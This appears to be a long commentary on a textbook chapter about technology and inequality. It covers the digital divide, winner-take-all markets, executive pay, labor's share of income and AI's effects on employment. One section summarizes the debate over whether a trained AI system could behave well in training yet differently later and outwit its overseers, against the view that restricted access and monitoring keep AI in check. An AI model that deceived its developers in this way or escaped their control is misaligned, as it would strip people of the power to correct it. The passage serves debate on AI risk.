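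Both models can use the same S-shaped curve, in which the share of a group online in year *t* is *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))). *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the speed of adoption and *m* is the year the group reaches half its ceiling. The groups have different values of *m* in both models, but *K* differs between groups only under stratification.

The models are hard to tell apart early on. Suppose *r* is 0.3, a rich group reaches half of its 95 percent ceiling in year 10, and a poor group reaches half of its own ceiling in year 20. The gap in year 10 is 43 points if the poor group's ceiling is also 95 percent, and 45 points if it is only 60 percent. By year 40, the gap is close to zero in the first case and 35 points in the second.

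Internet adoption in the United States is far enough along to judge the normalization model, which fits basic use well. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans over 65 who were online rose from about one in seven in 2000 to about nine in ten by 2024.

The global evidence is less clear. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications, estimated in *Facts and Figures 2025* that 94 percent of people in high-income countries used the Internet, against 23 percent in low-income countries. The older slides put Internet access in March 2011 at 11.4 percent in Africa and 58.3 percent in Europe, and the Union's 2025 figures are 36 percent and around 90 percent. The ratio of Europe's rate to Africa's halved, from about 5 to about 2.5, but the gap in percentage points grew. The two sources define Africa differently, so the comparison is rough.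 These numbers could fit either model, because most poor countries are still on the early part of the curve.

The quality of access looks more like stratification. In the same report, 5G mobile networks reached 84 percent of people in high-income countries and 4 percent in low-income ones. Each new technology opens a new gap, and poorer countries may always be catching up with the previous technology.

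Mark Warschauer, who studies technology in education, objected to the idea of a digital divide. He thought it reduced inequality to a matter of access and sorted people into two groups when they fall along a continuum. He also questioned the direction of cause and effect, since people may lack computers because they are disadvantaged.

The photograph of Ennis on the older slides refers to Warschauer's best example, from *Technology and Social Inclusion* (2003). In 1997, Ireland's telephone company awarded this town of 15,000 people more than $20 million to become an "Information Age Town". Unemployed residents received computers so that they could sign on for benefits from home. Many did not know how to use them and missed socializing at the benefits office, and some of the computers ended up on the black market. The runner-up towns had far less money and had to plan more carefully, and Warschauer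 thought they achieved more.

Online courses, which the chapter covered by the seventh edition, support his view. Universities offered courses for free, but Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente found in *The MOOC Pivot* (2019) that only about 3 percent of people who registered for Harvard's and MIT's courses in 2017–18 completed them. They also found that growth in enrollment had come mainly from affluent countries. Free access did little for people who lacked the time, preparation or English to benefit from the courses.

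### Winner-take-all markets

The chapter ends with a different kind of inequality, between the best performers in a field and the rest. The idea comes from *The Winner-Take-All Society*, a book by the economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook published in September 1995. Kirkus Reviews identified two features of the markets it describes: rewards depend on relative rather than absolute performance, and a few top performers receive most of them. Sport and entertainment had long worked this way. Frank and Cook argued that the pattern had spread to law, finance, publishing and other fields because technology lets the best performers serve a much larger market and because the norms that restrained top salaries had weakened. Frank also presented the argument in The American Prospect as an alternative to explanations of inequality based on tax cuts, trade and the decline of unions.

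The slides for the eighth edition illustrate the idea with two golfers. One drives the ball 315 yards on average and the other 288, a difference of 9 percent, but the first earns 51 times as much per tournament. Driving distance is an imperfect measure, since players win by taking fewer strokes. Average scores would make the point better, because only two or three strokes in 70 separate the stars from the players who struggle to keep their places. The fall from Furyk's 99 times to 51 doesn't show that rewards became more equal, because the players are different and the newer figure is per tournament.

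The University of British Columbia version of the 2011 slides lists three harms: fewer cultural goods, a severe penalty for falling slightly short, and "arms races" in which everyone spends more to stay in the same place. The remedies are legal limits (on working hours, for example), agreements among competitors (such as salary caps in sports leagues), and progressive taxation. The lecturer also lists benefits, such as watching the best actors and reading the same books as one's friends. The lecturer probably added these, because the seventh edition's contents list has headings for the harms and for ways of reducing them, but none for benefits.

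Frank and Cook's main objection was waste. In an invented example, the winner of a contest gets $1 million, everyone else gets nothing, and an ordinary job pays $50,000. If all have an equal chance, people will keep entering until there are 20 contestants, when the average reward is also $50,000. But the best of 20 may be barely better than the best of five, and the other 15 could have produced $750,000 worth of work in ordinary jobs. A 40 percent tax on the prize would cut the number of contestants to 12, so in this case progressive taxation makes the economy more productive as well as more equal.

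The argument from fairness is harder to make. *What is wrong with winner takes all* points out that critics all condemn such outcomes but seldom successfully explain why they are wrong. Rawls offers one possible answer, which depends on whether the large prizes benefit the worst off. Comparing two golfers cannot settle that question because it concerns the whole economy.

### Executive pay and labor's share

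The ratio of chief executives' pay to production workers' pay is now below 400 to 1 on the usual measures. The Economic Policy Institute, a research group with ties to the labor movement, calculated a ratio of 281 to 1 for 2024, compared with 21 to 1 in 1965. It compares chief executives' pay at the 350 largest American public companies by revenue with the pay of typical workers in the same industries. It counts stock options when executives cash them in, so the ratio rises and falls with the stock market. Companies must also disclose the ratio of their chief executive's pay to their own median employee's pay. By that method, the Associated Press found a ratio of 192 to 1 at the typical large company in 2024.

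Economists disagree about whether executives are winners in Frank and Cook's sense. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier argued in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008) that a slight difference in talent is worth a great deal at a huge company, and that pay had grown roughly in line with the size of large firms. The British Columbia lecturer similarly suggested that a slightly better chief executive might make an enormous difference. But Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001) that oil executives' pay rose with the price of oil, which had nothing to do with their talent.

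Executives' pay is part of labor income, so it doesn't measure the share of the economy that goes to workers as a group. International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. 2026 is on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

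AI may have contributed to the latest fall, but it cannot explain the long decline, which began decades before ChatGPT. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), Autor and colleagues proposed a cause much closer to Frank and Cook's. They found that sales had shifted toward the most productive companies in each industry, which spend a smaller share of their revenue on wages. The official figure also leaves out the self-employed, so when a taxi company employee becomes a contractor driving for an app, labor's measured share falls even if the driver earns the same.

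## Robots and artificial intelligence, from chess computers to generative AI

Most of "Work and Wealth" is about changes that had already happened when Quinn wrote it. In "Rise of the Robots?", the last section on automation, he looks ahead to machines that could do almost any job. According to a slide in Montana State University's copy of the older set, some experts expect machines to take over most jobs, and faster microprocessors have already led to several successes in artificial intelligence, the field of computer science concerned with intelligent behavior by machines. The slide ends with the question of what will happen as computers continue to get faster.

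### From a minivan to AlphaGo

The older slides list AI's achievements since 1995, starting with a minivan that steered itself across the United States. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. The list continues with Honda's ASIMO, a walking robot that can climb stairs and respond to gestures, a robotic vacuum cleaner from 2001, and five driverless vehicles that finished a 128-mile desert course in 2005. A photograph shows Watson, another IBM system, winning the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The later slides add Google's self-driving cars and their record up to 2015, as well as AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which is listed under 2017. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, that year, though its more famous victory over Lee Sedol came in 2016.

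Most of these, including Deep Blue, were demonstrations that put nobody out of work. Carnegie Mellon University's minivan steered itself for 98 percent of its trip, but researchers worked the accelerator and brake. Google's project, now called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, 25 years after the minivan's trip.

### Was it processor speed?

Deep Blue is the best example of a program succeeding through speed. It examined more than 100 million positions a second, so it could look further ahead than earlier programs. IBM had also improved how the program judged positions after Kasparov beat an earlier version in 1996.

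Improvements in processors explain the desert race results less well. When the American military's research agency first held the race, in March 2004, no vehicle got further than about seven miles. Five vehicles finished 19 months later, too soon for processor improvements to account for the difference. The teams had written better software, and the winning car had learned from examples to recognize drivable ground.

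AlphaGo's success is even harder to explain by computing speed. A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, against about 35 in chess, so a program cannot work through all the possible moves and replies. David Silver and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016) that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. It used neural networks, which learn from examples, to pick out the few moves worth considering. The version that beat Lee ran on 48 of Google's specialized chips, while a stronger version from 2017 ran on only four.

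Individual processors stopped getting much faster around 2005. Most of the later gains came from using many processors at once, which was Quinn's research field before he turned to ethics. Algorithms improved too. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown calculated in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that training a program to recognize images at a fixed level of accuracy took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would have cut the cost by a factor of only 11 over the same period.

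Computing power still matters a great deal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods that can use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. ChatGPT and its successors came from training neural networks on far more text with far more computing power. The slide's prediction of more capable machines was correct, but it left out the algorithms and data that they also needed.

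The philosopher John Searle made a related criticism of the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1999. According to Truthdig's *When Robots Run the Show*, Searle called Kurzweil's book "an extended reflection on the implications of Moore's Law" and complained that Kurzweil had failed to distinguish intelligence from consciousness. That distinction matters less for employment, because a machine can replace a worker without being conscious.

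### Six moral questions

The older slides then list five moral questions. Is it morally acceptable to build machines that leave human workers with nothing to do? Would living alongside intelligent robots be demoralizing? Should anyone develop an intelligent machine without a guarantee that it will be benevolent? What if someone uses such machines for evil? Would creative computers force people to rethink intellectual property? The slides for the seventh edition also include a question about computers constantly analyzing people's records, but none of the slides answer these questions.

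Some instructors have added questions. The lecturer at the University of British Columbia asked whether it is acceptable to create self-conscious AI. The Montana State copy includes seven questions from a 2005 *Wired* article by Jordan Pollack. In the one about jobs, Pollack asked whether local labor law should cover someone overseas who is paid $10 a day to control a robot that would replace a factory worker.

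U.S. federal appeals courts ruled in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor under patent law, and in 2025 that a copyrighted work needs a human author. A company that replaces its illustrators with software may therefore be unable to stop competitors from copying the pictures, which gives human illustrators a small advantage.

The questions of malicious use and record analysis are closely related. Martin Ford, whose interview accompanies the chapter in some editions, told Mills, in *Rise of the Robots*, that authoritarian states could use AI to control their populations. Police states have always collected more information than their officials could read, and software removes that limit on how much they can analyze.

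The games on the list offer some evidence about demoralization. Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying that even the best human player could no longer be the best at Go. But Minkyu Shin and colleagues found in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) that professionals made better moves after AlphaGo appeared, partly because they tried new ones. The professionals also kept their jobs, because audiences like to watch people play. Bookkeepers, who don't have an audience, may have more reason to feel demoralized.

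### Is it wrong to make labor obsolete?

John Danaher, a philosopher of law, makes a strong case in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that work is bad for most people, because employers have too much control over their lives, jobs are increasingly insecure, pay is unfairly distributed, and work takes over their free time. People put up with this because they need the money. Danaher argues that if machines could produce the same goods, people would be free to do something better.

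One objection is that a job provides more than money. Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog list four such benefits in *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016): becoming excellent at something, contributing to society, belonging to a community, and gaining recognition. Danaher can reply that people could find these in sport, volunteering or family life.

An objection about power is harder to answer. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people's labor. Workers can strike, and a government that ruins its citizens loses tax revenue. If machines did all the work, people would lose this leverage, even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted. A guaranteed income would then depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines.

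Oil-rich countries are a rough precedent, since their governments can raise money without much help from their citizens. Many of these countries are autocracies. Norway is not, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. The comparison suggests that Danaher's argument holds only if people secure their share of the wealth, and the power to defend it, before their labor loses its value. Under John Rawls's theory, the arrangement would also have to benefit the worst off.

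### Is a guarantee of benevolence necessary?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody should use anything like current methods to build a machine much more intelligent than people. Developers train a modern AI system until it behaves well instead of writing its goals line by line. A system can behave well in training for reasons that lead to very different behavior later. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they might not get a second attempt with a machine that could outwit everyone.

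Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the damage an AI system can do depends on the power people give it as well as on its intelligence. A company can restrict what a system can access, monitor it and keep people in charge of important decisions, as it would with other dangerous equipment. They also expect AI to spread through the economy slowly enough for people to find and correct many of the problems. On this view, it is a mistake to require a guarantee, because no useful technology has one.

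The two sides disagree mainly about whether people could recover from a failure. Regulators approve drugs that harm a few patients because doctors can stop prescribing them. If a failure could be permanent and affect everyone, a much stricter standard is reasonable, even if a guarantee is impossible. Ford told Mills that the danger of AI killing people is far in the future, though he would not dismiss it completely. He thought researchers had a more immediate duty to ask whether their work could take over a job, and to explain its likely effects to policymakers.

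### Martin Ford and the limits of retraining

An interview with Ford, who founded a software company in Silicon Valley, ends the chapter in Quinn's sixth and seventh editions, and probably in the fifth. Pearson's contents lists for the eighth and ninth editions do not include interviews, so this one may have been dropped. Ford's best-known book, *Rise of the Robots* (2015), has almost the same title as Quinn's subsection, which Quinn named ten years earlier.

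The interview matters because Ford disagrees with the usual advice that workers who lose their jobs should get more education. In *Rise of the Robots* he argues that predictability exposes a job to automation, however much schooling the job requires. If someone could learn a job by studying a detailed record of everything the last person did, software may be able to learn it too. That applies to much of law and accounting as well as to warehouse work. Retraining then leaves more people competing for a shrinking number of jobs, and Miami Book Fair's *Martin Ford* summarizes his conclusion that training and education will not solve the problem this time.

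In a newspaper interview, *Martin Ford, on the robots coming for your job* (2015), Ford predicted that there would eventually be too few jobs for most people, perhaps in 10 or 20 years. He thought health care would keep its jobs longest but could not employ everyone. He also worried that businesses would lose customers, since people without wages cannot buy what the machines make. He proposed a basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He later suggested to Mills that high school graduates should receive slightly more than dropouts, so that young people would still have a reason to study.

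In Carnegie Council's *Humans Need Not Apply* (2016), the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan was more optimistic. He expected automation to create new kinds of jobs that nobody could yet imagine, but he too thought the crucial issue was who would get the wealth.

Martin Ford's record as a forecaster is mixed. He said in 2015 that radiologists could become obsolete, and hospitals were still short of them ten years later. In 2017 he put artists among the workers least vulnerable to automation, five years before image generators became popular. Mass unemployment has not arrived either, though his 20-year forecast runs until 2035. According to his website, a new edition of his book came out in June 2026.

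### What AI can do

The slides for the eighth edition end with the question of whether AI will bring massive job losses. The answer depends on what AI can do and on what employers choose to do with it.

The Remote Labor Index is one of the most direct measures of the first. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). It uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video production. An AI system receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Newer systems have done far better.

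Even a high score would not mean that AI can do the same share of jobs. The index leaves out projects that require working with a client or a team, which is a large part of most jobs. A client also has to check the AI's work. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, while an AI attempt costs $20 and checking it costs $30. A client who tries AI first, and hires the freelancer if it fails, spends $245 on average at a success rate of 2.5 percent and $170 at 40 percent. AI starts to save money at 25 percent, so in this invented example, steady progress would have no effect on freelancers for a long time, and then they would suddenly lose a lot of work.

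### What employers have done

So far, employers have replaced far fewer people with AI than these abilities might suggest. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6 percent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI and 9 percent credited AI with a promotion. If the survey is representative, 3 percent is close to five million people since 2023, but American employers lay off about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. Workers may be wrong about why they lost a job, and they cannot report jobs that employers never advertised.

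Two studies from 2025 also found little effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched official records with surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. They ruled out an average effect of more than 1 percent on earnings or hours. Chatbot users saved only about 3 percent of their time. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, by Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab, compared how the mix of American occupations changed after ChatGPT's release with how it changed after earlier technologies arrived. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the early years of the Internet, but the change had started before ChatGPT's release.

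The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when AI was far less capable, and measures of the whole economy can miss damage to a small group. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found such damage in records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed work, after accounting for other changes at each firm. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than helps people do it.

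In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 19 percent and still found no widespread job losses across the economy. The earlier figure of 16 percent used a different method, so the apparent increase is misleading. On the newer measure, the gap was about 15 percent in July 2025, according to 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*. Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring, so it does not mean that employers dismissed 19 percent of these young workers. The gap is also relative to less exposed occupations. If employment in those occupations had grown from 100 to 110, a 19 percent gap would leave exposed occupations at about 89.

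It is also uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when the researchers take education into account, and some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. Critics have blamed higher interest rates, which made companies cut hiring from 2022 on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in February 2026 that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more.

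Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey and found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Counting those who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but the broader rate also showed no significant increase that summer. This is consistent with the payroll figures, because a graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a restaurant job is not unemployed. The survey result is still good evidence against the massive job losses in the slides' question.

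### Software engineers

A table of growing and shrinking occupations in the publisher's slides lists software engineers among the growing ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects growth, projecting that employment of software developers will rise by about 16 percent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. But it projects a 6 percent decline for computer programmers, whom it counts separately because they mainly write code to other people's designs.

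These totals combine age groups that fared differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the number of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its late-2022 peak by July 2025, while older groups kept growing. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) can help explain such a split. When a company adopts AI, higher productivity can increase its demand for all its workers, but AI also changes the tasks each type of worker does. If AI takes over most of junior developers' tasks, the company needs fewer of them, even while it hires additional senior developers.

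The table may therefore be accurate about the occupation and still mislead the students who read it, many of whom hope to start in these junior jobs. Employers could also regret the cuts. As 冷眸 points out, beginners develop judgment by doing the simple, low-risk tasks that AI now does, and companies that stop hiring them may later run short of experienced people.
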